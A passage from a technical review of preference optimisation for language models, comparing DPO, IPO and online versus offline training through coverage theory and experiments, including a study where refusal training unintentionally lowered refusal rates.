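The most damaging case of displacement on record occurred in training on answers the models had written themselves. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model chose between them.

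After one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training lowered the probability of both refusals in a pair and made compliant answers more likely. This is the same effect as in the "No" and "Never" result, but with whole answers. The pairs were as close to on-policy as a fixed dataset can be, but the similarity between the two refusals in each pair caused the drop in refusals.

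Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop. The chosen refusals still lost probability on average, so displacement can occur without harm. Five per cent of this dataset is about 18 pairs, less than one batch, and the much shorter training may account for some of the benefit.

Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs written by various other models, in which the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was compliant. The chosen refusals became more probable, and the refusal rate did not drop. This does not show that external data is safer in general, because these pairs differ from the self-generated ones in the contrast between chosen and rejected answers as well as in source.

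The learning rates also differed. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues tried five rates with three seeds each and kept the largest rate at which the loss ended lower than it began. For both models, this was 5 × 10⁻⁶ with self-generated pairs and 10⁻⁶ with external ones. The higher rate may have deepened the collapse in refusals. But training on the external pairs was unstable at a rate that worked for the self-generated pairs, as premise 3 would predict, though the sharper contrast within each external pair could have the same effect.

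However, the change in the chosen answers' log-probability varied more across runs with self-generated pairs than with external ones. Over three runs per dataset, its standard deviation was 22.1 with self-generated pairs and 3.0 with external ones for Llama, and 5.3 and 3.2 for Gemma. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and training on the self-generated pairs used a higher learning rate, so the source of the answers may not explain the difference.

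## Coverage: what a fixed dataset can and cannot teach

Even if training always reached the lowest possible loss, the policy could learn only what the preference pairs determine. How much they determine depends on coverage, which is how well the sampled answers represent those the target policy would give. Premise 2 is essentially a claim about coverage. If the data cover the target policy's likely answers poorly, policies with the same loss can behave very differently on those answers.

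### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Let μ be the distribution that produced the answers in a dataset. It covers a policy π with constant C if

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

In the four-answer example, the reference model gave answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01. Its coverage constant is 1.7 for a policy that always writes A and 100 for one that always writes C.

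Global coverage means that one constant bounds this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and IPO need global coverage for any performance guarantee, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF.

"Online" has a narrow meaning here, because the RLHF in the analysis trains its reward model on a fixed set of pairs and collects no new preference labels. The theorem therefore compares two uses of the same fixed pairs and does not directly apply to DPO with refreshed pairs.

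Suppose the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on answers from the reference model. The shortfall in the objective J, which is reward minus β times the KL divergence, then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

RLHF has the smaller constant because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. After subtracting this penalty, its policy must score at least as well as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. If learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, moving away from the reference can raise the reward by at most 2R′, so the divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β. DPO applies its penalty only through the answers in the data, so nothing limits the divergence on other answers.

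For a language model, the global constant is at least N, the number of possible answers, because the least likely answer has a probability of at most 1/N. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰. The local constant can be large too. Song and colleagues point out that a KL divergence of k still allows an answer's probability under the policy to be around exp(k/π(y|x)) times its probability under the reference model. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, k can reach 20, and for an answer that the policy gives half the time, this ratio could then be 10¹⁷. RLHF's guarantee is useful only if the reference model's coverage happens to be better than this.

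### A policy that fits every pair

The proof that DPO needs global coverage relies on an example with three answers, one of which is missing from the data. The figures below are for one instance of that example, with β = 0.1.

| Answer | Reference | Best policy | Another policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Absent from the data | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

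As in the IPO example of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, both policies prefer the first answer to the second by 3 to 1, so they have the same loss on every pair. But the second policy gives the answer absent from the data 63% of the time. Its implicit reward is 0.1 too low on each of the two known answers, which at β = 0.1 divides both probabilities by e and leaves 1 − 1/e for the third. The damage from the same reward error grows quickly as β falls, and at β = 0.01 the absent answer would get 99.995% of the probability.

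Since the reference model never gives the absent answer, the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞. Little changes with a real language model, which gives every answer a nonzero probability. If the reference probability were 10⁻¹⁰, the divergence would be about 14 and the penalty 1.4, while the rewards of the two known answers differ by only 0.11. The problem therefore remains even when rewards are bounded and the implicit reward is nearly right wherever there are data.

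It proves that a bad policy exists among those with low loss, but not that gradient descent would reach that policy from the reference model. If each answer has its own logit, gradient descent would not reach it, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays there.

Training can even make a good answer more likely when it is missing from the preference data, if it shares features with answers that are included. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers, each described by 16 features, and drew 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50. The best answer was not among those 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely, while the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell. This likelihood displacement was beneficial because the model could learn from the pairs which features judges liked, and the best answer had more of them.

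They then ran DPO on 500 answers with no shared features, using pairs drawn from only half of them. The average probability of the answers absent from the pairs rose, whatever their quality. This is puzzling because plain gradient descent from a uniform start leaves the absent answers' logits unchanged and can only increase the sum of exponentials over the others, which should make the absent answers less likely. The optimiser or the starting weights may explain the difference.

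### Coverage as a ratio of variances

If features carry over from one answer to another, the ratio of probabilities is too strict a measure. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a ratio of feature covariances instead. Each answer has a feature vector φ(x, y), and V(π) is the covariance matrix of these vectors over the answers that π gives to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of a target π* by a sampler π is the smallest C for which

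$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\, V(\pi)$$

This means that in every direction of feature space, the variance of the target's answers is at most C times that of the sampler's. Variance is the right quantity because a preference pair carries information only about the difference in reward between its two answers. If all sampled answers are equally polite, no pair can show how much judges value politeness.

In the earlier example, the four answers share a single feature that runs from +1 for A to −2 for D. Suppose the target gives each answer a quarter of the time. The coverage constant based on the ratio of probabilities is 25, because the reference model gives C and D only 1% each. The ratio of variances is only 3.8, since the feature's variance is 1.25 under the target and 0.33 under the reference. This ratio is smaller because it takes the shared feature into account, which lets a model learn a good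 deal about C and D from comparisons of A with B.

Both definitions compare the data with the target policy, and neither depends on whether the current policy would have written the answers. So Premise 1 could be true even when coverage is good. Varied answers from other models might cover the target policy better than the model's own samples do.

### Why fresh batches can help

Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO under several assumptions. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. Policies have the linear softmax form, which multiplies the reference probability by exp(θ·φ(x, y)) and rescales, and feature vectors have length at most 1. The target policy is realisable, meaning that some θ* within distance R of the reference reproduces it exactly. The features of the target policy's answers must vary in every direction. They also place a mild condition on how coverage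 worsens with distance from the target.

Let C(r) be the worst coverage offered by any policy within distance r of θ*. It is at most e^(2r) and can be far smaller. The first theorem applies to a learner whose only data are n pairs from the reference model. For the hardest combination of target and reference model, the learner's error in θ is at least of order √(C(R)/n) whatever method it uses, leaving out the number of features. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes at least C(R)/ε² pairs, up to constants. If the answers came from another model, that model's coverage would replace C(R).

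On-policy DPO escapes this by changing its sampler. In each round the policy writes n new pairs, and DPO minimises the loss on that batch alone, keeping the original reference model. If the policy was within distance r_k of the target, the next one is, with high probability, within

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx K\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where K collects the remaining factors. A closer policy has better coverage, so its answers are more informative and the next error is smaller still. The paper calls this the coverage improvement principle.

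For example, suppose K = 1, R = 5, C(r) equals its upper limit e^(2r), and each batch contains C(5) ≈ 22,026 pairs.

| Pairs so far | Coverage constant of the current sampler | Error, on-policy | Error, all pairs from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,026 | 22,026 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 44,052 | 7.4 | 0.018 | 0.71 |
| 66,078 | 1.04 | 0.007 | 0.58 |

To bring its error down to 0.01, the fixed sampler would need about 220 million pairs.

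Once the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, offline learning multiplies the coverage constant by 1/ε², or 10,000, while on-policy DPO multiplies it by ln(1/ε), about 4.6, up to constants and a further logarithm of R. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation.

The total number of pairs shrinks by much less in many cases, because the on-policy bound contains a second term, R²/ε², that does not depend on the coverage constant. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, this term is 1 million. If the coverage constant is 1,000, offline learning needs at least 10 million pairs, while on-policy DPO needs about 1 million. If the constant is 100 or less, the bounds show no reduction.

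The analysis also bears on how to allocate a labelling budget across rounds. Under a somewhat stronger condition on C(r), batches can start large, shrink as coverage improves, and grow again in a final round that brings high precision. The analysis gives no reason to refresh the data at every update, because each round in the theory solves its batch completely before sampling again, which this report calls iterative training.

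### What happened in the experiments

Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to summarise, with a larger Pythia model as the judge. In the on-policy arm, they generated new pairs in each of five rounds, while in the other arm they made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both arms used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, and the results are averages over five runs. The on-policy arm improved from round to round, while DPO on fixed pairs levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

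They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat and compared DPO with methods that learn directly from a reward model's scores. Preference distillation replaces each yes-or-no label with the probability implied by the scores. REBEL fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in score. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which were 32.0 before training.

| Method | Fixed pairs, after the last pass | Fresh, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
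|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL, calibrated rewards | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Fresh pairs gave the better final score in all three comparisons. Round 1 uses answers from the starting model, so its score should nearly match that of a single pass over the fixed pairs. Measured against round 1, further passes over the fixed pairs raised DPO's score by about 1.4 points, lowered preference distillation's by about as much, and lowered REBEL's by 7 points. The effect of reusing old pairs therefore varied between methods, and for DPO it also varied between the two tasks.

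REBEL also declined on fresh data after round 3, but only by 0.9 points, which is well within the benchmark's evaluation noise. The decline is therefore weak evidence for the theory, which predicts it because REBEL replaces the reference model with the latest policy each round and applies the whole reward again. At β = 1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 after one round and by 148 after five, so the policy moves towards giving a single answer per prompt. The calibrated version subtracts the part of the reward that the policy already reflects.

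The on-policy arms were trained on three to five times as many distinct pairs, which may account for part of their gain. However, Google DeepMind's test with an online run's answers in shuffled order is evidence that diversity is not the whole explanation. The experiments also did not vary the learning rate within a method, so they show which arm scored higher but not which was easier to tune.

### When the model's own answers are not enough

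The lower bound applies to the hardest case, and the upper bound is very loose. With 100 features, R = 10 and β = 0.1, the factor K exceeds two billion, and the required batch size is K times the coverage constant. The language model experiments used far fewer pairs, so the theorem does not guarantee their results, though it describes a mechanism that may be at work in them.

A model can learn from its own answers only if some of them are good. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that online DPO can fail even when there are only two possible answers. For β below about 0.087, they construct a reference model that rarely gives the better answer. If each round collects one pair, then with constant probability every policy in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02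 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01, so the problem is serious only when β is small. Offline DPO fails in the same way, so premise 4 cannot hold for every starting model.

Their remedy, XPO, makes the policy explore deliberately. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one, ỹ, from the reference model, and the method adds a single term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

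Minimising the extra term in XPO lowers the probability of answers the reference model already gives, which leaves more probability for other answers. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of preference pairs XPO needs does not depend on how well the reference model covers the target, provided there is a distribution that covers the possible policies well. In a small experiment, XPO matched other DPO variants with fewer preference labels.

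Not every such exploration bonus works. Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at about the same time, and Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under a KL penalty these bonuses leave the set of resulting policies unchanged. The bonuses favour reward models under which the best attainable objective is high. Adding a constant to every answer's reward raises that objective without changing any preference, so the bonus can grow without the policy exploring anything new. With some divergences other than KL, the same formula favours answers the reference model already gives often. Li and colleagues propose a version that encourages rarer answers more strongly.

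Fixed data can also be more useful than the comparison with DPO suggests. Kim and colleagues design a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution over prompts and answers chosen before training. They choose that distribution to minimise the largest uncertainty about any answer's reward, a standard idea from experimental design. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² pairs each are then enough, where d is the number of features, and the bound no longer contains the coverage constant. Many of the designed answers would be improbable under the model, which is where the trouble starts according to premise 1. The method assumes known features and requires a calculation over every possible answer to each prompt. Kim and colleagues do not test it on a language model.

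Offline learning does not inherently require global coverage either. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an offline algorithm that competes with any target policy the data cover. The algorithm uses pessimism, trusting a reward estimate less where data are scarce, but Song and colleagues judge it computationally intractable. They also conjecture that covering only the optimal policy would not be enough for ordinary RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi therefore overstate the result in their survey when they present such coverage as the condition Song and colleagues proved sufficient.

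### The loss matters as well as the data

With the data held fixed, the choice of loss changes how much poor coverage costs. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, bound the divergence between the target and any policy whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{M}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}$$

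C is again a coverage constant, M is the largest size Δ can take, and c is the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as Δ moves away from its best value. Coverage and curvature appear as the ratio C/c, so halving the curvature does as much harm as doubling the coverage constant.

DPO's logistic loss flattens as Δ grows, while a squared loss like IPO's has the same curvature with respect to βΔ everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues tested both on a fixed summarisation dataset with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. By the end of training, Δ averaged about 73 under the logistic loss and the curvature had fallen to 0.00066. Under the squared loss, Δ averaged 4.7 and the curvature was 2.0. The difference in curvature alone is equivalent to making coverage about 3,000 times worse. The bound is not useful for prediction when Δ is about 73, since e⁷³ is more than 10³¹.

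The scores moved in the direction the bound suggests. The logistic loss produced its best summaries at 2,000 steps and then collapsed, as the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell steeply. The squared loss peaked at a similar step but did not decline afterwards. Among β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the logistic loss did best at 0.1, whereas the squared loss showed no significant difference between the three.

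This result comes closest to measuring sensitivity among the results on coverage. Changing the loss while keeping the data the same removed most of the dependence on the stopping point and on β, so off-policy data cannot be the only cause of that dependence. The experiment used one model on one task, with no sweep of learning rates and no measurement of variation across seeds.

### From error to sensitivity

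These theorems are not enough to support premise 3. In the linear setting of Kim and colleagues, the DPO loss is strongly convex and has exactly one minimum, so training reaches the same policy with any ordering of the data and any learning rate low enough to converge. Poor coverage makes that policy inaccurate and makes it vary from one collected set of pairs to another, but on a given dataset the seed does not affect the final policy.

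Alignment training can be sensitive to its settings when it stops before the minimum, as it usually does. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with a curvature of 1 in well-covered directions and 0.01 in a poorly covered one. After t small steps with learning rate η, gradient descent closes a fraction 1 − exp(−ηht) of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature h. With ηt = 10, it closes practically all of the distance in the well-covered directions and about 10% in the poorly covered one. Doubling the learning rate changes practically nothing in the well-covered directions but raises the figure for the poorly covered one to 18%. If the policy's own answers vary along the poorly covered direction, its behaviour depends on the learning rate and the stopping point.

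This sketch gives premise 3 a possible mechanism for those two settings. Optimisers such as Adam would change the figures, and explaining an effect of the random seed would need a further argument about noise between batches or networks with many minima. A direct test would vary the data's coverage while keeping the prompts, number of pairs, judge and loss the same, and measure the spread of scores over learning rates and seeds at each level of coverage.

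## Experiments that change only how fresh the answers are

Two studies come close to such a test by holding the loss fixed and changing when the policy samples the answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used T5 models, which are small and old by current standards. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared several refresh intervals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

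Both build on the idea of running DPO-style losses online. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early version by Guo and colleagues, called online AI feedback. At each iteration, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a second language model picks the better one, and the current model trains on the pair with DPO, IPO or a similar loss. Offline training uses the same loss, so an experimenter can replace old answers with new ones without changing it.

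### Two arms, one source of judgements

Online training needs a judge for its new answers, and a judge with better information would give it an unfair advantage. Tang and colleagues designed their experiment to rule this out. They took four public sets of preference pairs: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a website where visitors judge two chatbots side by side. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels. They then used this "golden preference model" in place of human raters, and relabelled every pair with it.

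The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy with IPO directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then ran IPO on answers from the current policy, using that preference model to choose between them. The golden model labelled none of the online arm's training answers, so both arms used the same judgements.

For the final scores, the golden model compared each policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. The opponent was a policy trained online on the golden model's choices. A win rate near 50% on that many prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

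Before either arm began, supervised fine-tuning had trained the policy to imitate both answers in every pair. The offline answers were external, but Tang and colleagues treat them as roughly the starting policy's own samples. Premise 1, that external answers are often improbable under the policy, therefore hardly applied at the start of training and could become true only as the policy moved away from its starting point.

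### Win rate at a given distance

Training a policy for longer, or with a weaker penalty, moves it further from where it started. To account for this, Tang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy, which they treat as a budget. In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. The fall is over-optimisation, in which the score being trained on keeps rising while true quality drops.

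At the same divergence, the online arm generally had a higher win rate. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four tasks, by a wide margin on summarisation and helpfulness and by a smaller margin on the other two.

The offline arm got more tuning than the online arm. The online arm used a single configuration, with 4,000 updates, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. For the offline arm, Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵), β (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and the number of updates (4,000 and 20,000), and pooled the results. These values of β set IPO's target for Δ at 5, 1 and 0.5. The offline arm still did worse, although pooling so many runs should have favoured it.

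The online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarisation task. Tang and colleagues did not retune it for the other three tasks, where it also beat the offline sweep. This suggests that online training may not need careful tuning for each task, but with only one online configuration per task, we can't measure how much its performance varies with the configuration.

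### The same answers in a different order

The arms still differed in more than timing, since the online arm trained on different answers with labels from a different model. In a second experiment that removed these differences, Tang and colleagues saved every batch of pairs from the online run and trained a fresh copy of the starting policy on them. Training on the batches in their original order reproduces the online run, because each update applies the same data to the same parameters. They then shuffled the saved pairs, which changes only when the policy trains on each prompt, answer and label.

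In a fully shuffled run of 4,000 updates, the policy that wrote an answer is on average about 1,300 updates away from the policy training on it. On every task except Chat Arena, offline training on this data did little better than on the original pairs, even after tuning the learning rate and β, so having the right answers in the dataset was not enough to match online training. On Chat Arena, shuffled data came close to the online result.

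Exact timing was not necessary either. As Tang and colleagues increased the amount of shuffling, performance stayed level for a while before it dropped.

However, shuffling is a harsher test than ageing alone, because about half the answers in a shuffled run come from a later policy than the one being trained. Early updates may therefore use answers that the policy would not yet write. In ordinary offline training on the model's own samples, the only problem is that answers come from an earlier policy.

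The replays also showed, by accident, how sensitive training is to small changes in the data. If a machine failure lost one or two batches, or if the same text was split into different tokens, the learning curves departed drastically from the original. When the data matched exactly, training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of each other. Rounding differences in the hardware slowly widened the gap, but the final policies performed similarly. Light shuffling also changes the data stream, but it left the relation between win rate and divergence nearly unchanged, so learning curves can separate without much change in quality.

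All of these experiments used IPO. Tang and colleagues expect the results to carry over to DPO because the two losses give similar curves of win rate against divergence. That similarity may not extend to stability. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems, with four seeds for each loss. After 1,000 updates, the log-probability of the correct solution exceeded that of the incorrect one by 152 to 2,219 under DPO and by 4.9 to 7.1 under IPO. They attribute DPO's spread to the order of the data. The spread does not show that the DPO models differed in quality, because the margin does not measure how well a model performs.

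### Quality, loss and size

Shuffling might do harm because it moves weak answers from early in the online run to late in training. If so, training on uniformly good answers should help. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to generate both answers in each pair, relabelled the pairs with the golden model, and trained offline for 20,000 updates at several learning rates. The trained policy was only slightly better than the starting policy, even though the data came from a much stronger one.

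They regard this as a failure of theory, which they read as predicting an improvement on whatever policy generated the data. But IPO's optimum maximises the win rate against that policy minus β times the divergence from the starting policy, so it can fall short of the policy that generated the data if that policy is far from the starting one. The experiment still shows that good answers alone are not sufficient.

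The offline policies learned to rank the fixed pairs correctly 60 to 70% of the time, while the online policies, which wrote better answers, stayed just below 50%. Poor ranking of those pairs therefore does not seem to explain why the offline policies wrote worse answers. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy on pairs had little relation to win rate. The probability of the chosen answers in the fixed dataset fell in every run, most steeply in the offline ones. The online runs did not train on those answers, so the fall there may only mean that the policy had shifted to other answers. No policy ranked its own samples significantly better than chance.

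The most informative test changed the loss. Best-of-2 training drops the rejected answer and imitates the chosen one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bo2}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

With this loss, online training still beat ordinary offline training except on Chat Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. But the shuffled replay now matched the online run, so the order of the answers, which had mattered under IPO, did not matter under imitation.

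The squeezing effect is a plausible reason for the difference, because IPO also pushes the rejected answer down, and that answer is improbable if the policy no longer writes it or does not write it yet. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

With larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the shuffled replay came closer to online training on two of three tasks, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. For larger models, then, the timing of answers may matter less than which answers the dataset contains. Tang and colleagues also cut the batch size and the number of updates for these models, so size was not the only change.

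### One answer close to the starting policy

In their last experiment, Tang and colleagues varied which policies generated the two answers in each offline pair. The golden model labelled all the pairs.

| Who wrote the two answers | Near the starting policy | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, roughly the starting policy twice | Both | Among the best |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 updates | One | Among the best |
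| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 updates | Neither | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 updates, twice | Neither | Worse |

Having at least one of the two answers come from the starting policy helped most. A wider difference between the answers did not help by itself. Which of the top two datasets performed better depended on the task. Tang and colleagues suggest that data with answers from the starting policy are nearly on-policy for the first updates, so offline training can make at least one sound improvement.

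A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* covers a related case, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. The gradient of the DPO loss is then close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, with an added term that keeps the policy near the reference model. The quality of the chosen answers therefore limits how far the policy can improve. If something similar holds for Tang and colleagues' mixed pairs, an answer from the starting policy makes a pair usable, but the amount of possible improvement depends on the other answer.

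### From never refreshing to refreshing at every update

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the refresh interval s from infinity (offline) to 1 (online). All the answers came from the model being trained, and in the offline runs they came only from its starting version. The gap between offline and online training in this study therefore measures the effect of the answers' age, not of using another model's answers.

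The first task was instruction following on 1,000 real user prompts. The generator wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Every DPO run used the same learning rate, β (0.01) and frozen reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of answers and makes those above the group's average more likely. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, another set of user requests, with two language models as judges.

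| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the answers every ten updates added 28.4 points to the offline win rate in the first column. Refreshing at every update added another 1.5, which is about the size of the evaluation noise. The runs with s = 5 scored below both neighbouring settings on AlpacaEval 2 (4.4 points below online DPO) but above both on Arena-Hard with the first judge. Staleness alone should change scores steadily with s, so the irregular order suggests that separate training runs differ by a few points for other reasons.

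Repeated training on the same pairs may explain part of the offline run's deficit. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates go through the 1,000 prompts 48 times. If the offline answers were written in advance, as Lanchantin and colleagues describe, the offline run would have trained on each pair dozens of times while the other runs kept getting new ones. Kim and colleagues' comparison of fixed and fresh pairs had the same weakness, though with only a few passes.

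The gains on instructions did not carry over to mathematics. The online model that won 83.1% of comparisons solved 35.0% of the problems in the Math500 test, down from 47.4% before training. There is no Math500 score for the offline model, so it is unclear whether fresh answers caused the drop.

The second task was mathematics, with about 257,000 training problems and a program that checked final answers. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

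| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) |

All the refreshed runs beat offline training by 3.5 to 5.2 points on Math500 and differ little from one another. The standard errors come from 50 sampled solutions per problem, not from repeated training runs.

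An interval of 100 updates gave the highest Math500 score, but Lanchantin and colleagues found it too unstable to use on instructions. A hundred updates cover about 2.5% of the mathematics problems but go through the instruction prompts more than three times. The smaller β on instructions also let the policy move further between refreshes. No interval is therefore safe for every task, although in both tasks the policy could train on answers several updates old without clearly performing worse.

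Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, also found that DPO did not need new answers at every update. In their instruction-following runs, sampling every 32 updates worked best, and sampling at every update gave worse results. GRPO was more sensitive to stale answers. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics, sampling every 64 updates was significantly worse than sampling at every update, with the same total amount of data. Work on asynchronous reinforcement learning has studied this kind of staleness more closely.

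### A fresh reference model as a rival explanation

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the answers, while the offline run kept its reference model frozen. The five-point gap on Math500 therefore combines the effect of fresher answers with the effect of updating the reference model.

The second effect, from refreshing the reference model, can be large. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with DPO on on-policy answers and varied only how often they refreshed the reference. The best accuracy was 50% with a frozen reference, 68% when they refreshed it every 2,000 updates, and 73% when they refreshed it every 200. They attribute the gains to the weight σ(−βΔ), which each refresh resets to one half.

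Liu and colleagues tested whether a fresh reference model could replace fresh answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO in three ways and measured length-controlled win rates, using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Answers | Reference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old, self-generated | Frozen | 18.1 |
| New every 32 updates | Refreshed every 32 updates | 25.0 |
| Old, self-generated | Refreshed at every update, with clipping | 24.8 |

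Clipping limits the ratio of the policy's probability for each token to the reference model's, in this case to between 0.22 and 4.5. Most of the gain in the third run came from the refreshed reference, but the run also needed clipping to match online training. The two runs on old answers used the same learning rate and β, so the improvement did not come from tuning those. The online run used half that learning rate.

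Old answers were good enough for this model once the rest of the method changed. It also made little difference which model wrote them, since offline DPO scored 18.6 on answers from Gemma-2-9B. This does not hold in general. For Gemma-2-27B, offline DPO scored 48.6 on answers from Llama-3-8B and 56.6 on answers from Gemma-2-9B, although the two runs used different values of β. Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not work on every dataset, and that training on answers the starting model was unlikely to produce gave worse results.

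None of this explains the larger gap in Lanchantin and colleagues' work. Their instruction-following runs all used the same frozen reference model, and refreshing the answers still added almost 30 points. It is unknown whether refreshing the reference model would have given the offline run the same gain.

### How the training runs failed

Fresh answers did not prevent all instability. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, though they do not break these failures down by refresh interval. Their main remedy was to raise epsilon, a setting of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the recent size of its gradients plus epsilon, so a very small epsilon allows almost full-sized steps even when the gradient is close to zero. If a parameter's gradients are steady at 10⁻⁶, an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ gives 99% of a full step, and one of 10⁻⁴ gives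 about 1%.

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that where the loss is nearly flat, a small epsilon lets noise move the model's weights substantially. They used 10⁻⁴ for mathematics and kept 10⁻⁸ for instructions, where they clipped gradients ten times more tightly. A larger epsilon slows training, but they say a higher learning rate or looser clipping can offset this. A stable run therefore depended on several settings at once.

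When online DPO was trained on mathematics with a frozen reference model, answers sometimes became extremely short and the reward on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, so the chosen answers tended to be shorter. Each refresh of the generator then supplied even shorter answers to learn from. Updating the reference model along with the generator prevented this collapse. On instruction tasks, answers grew longer instead, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores.

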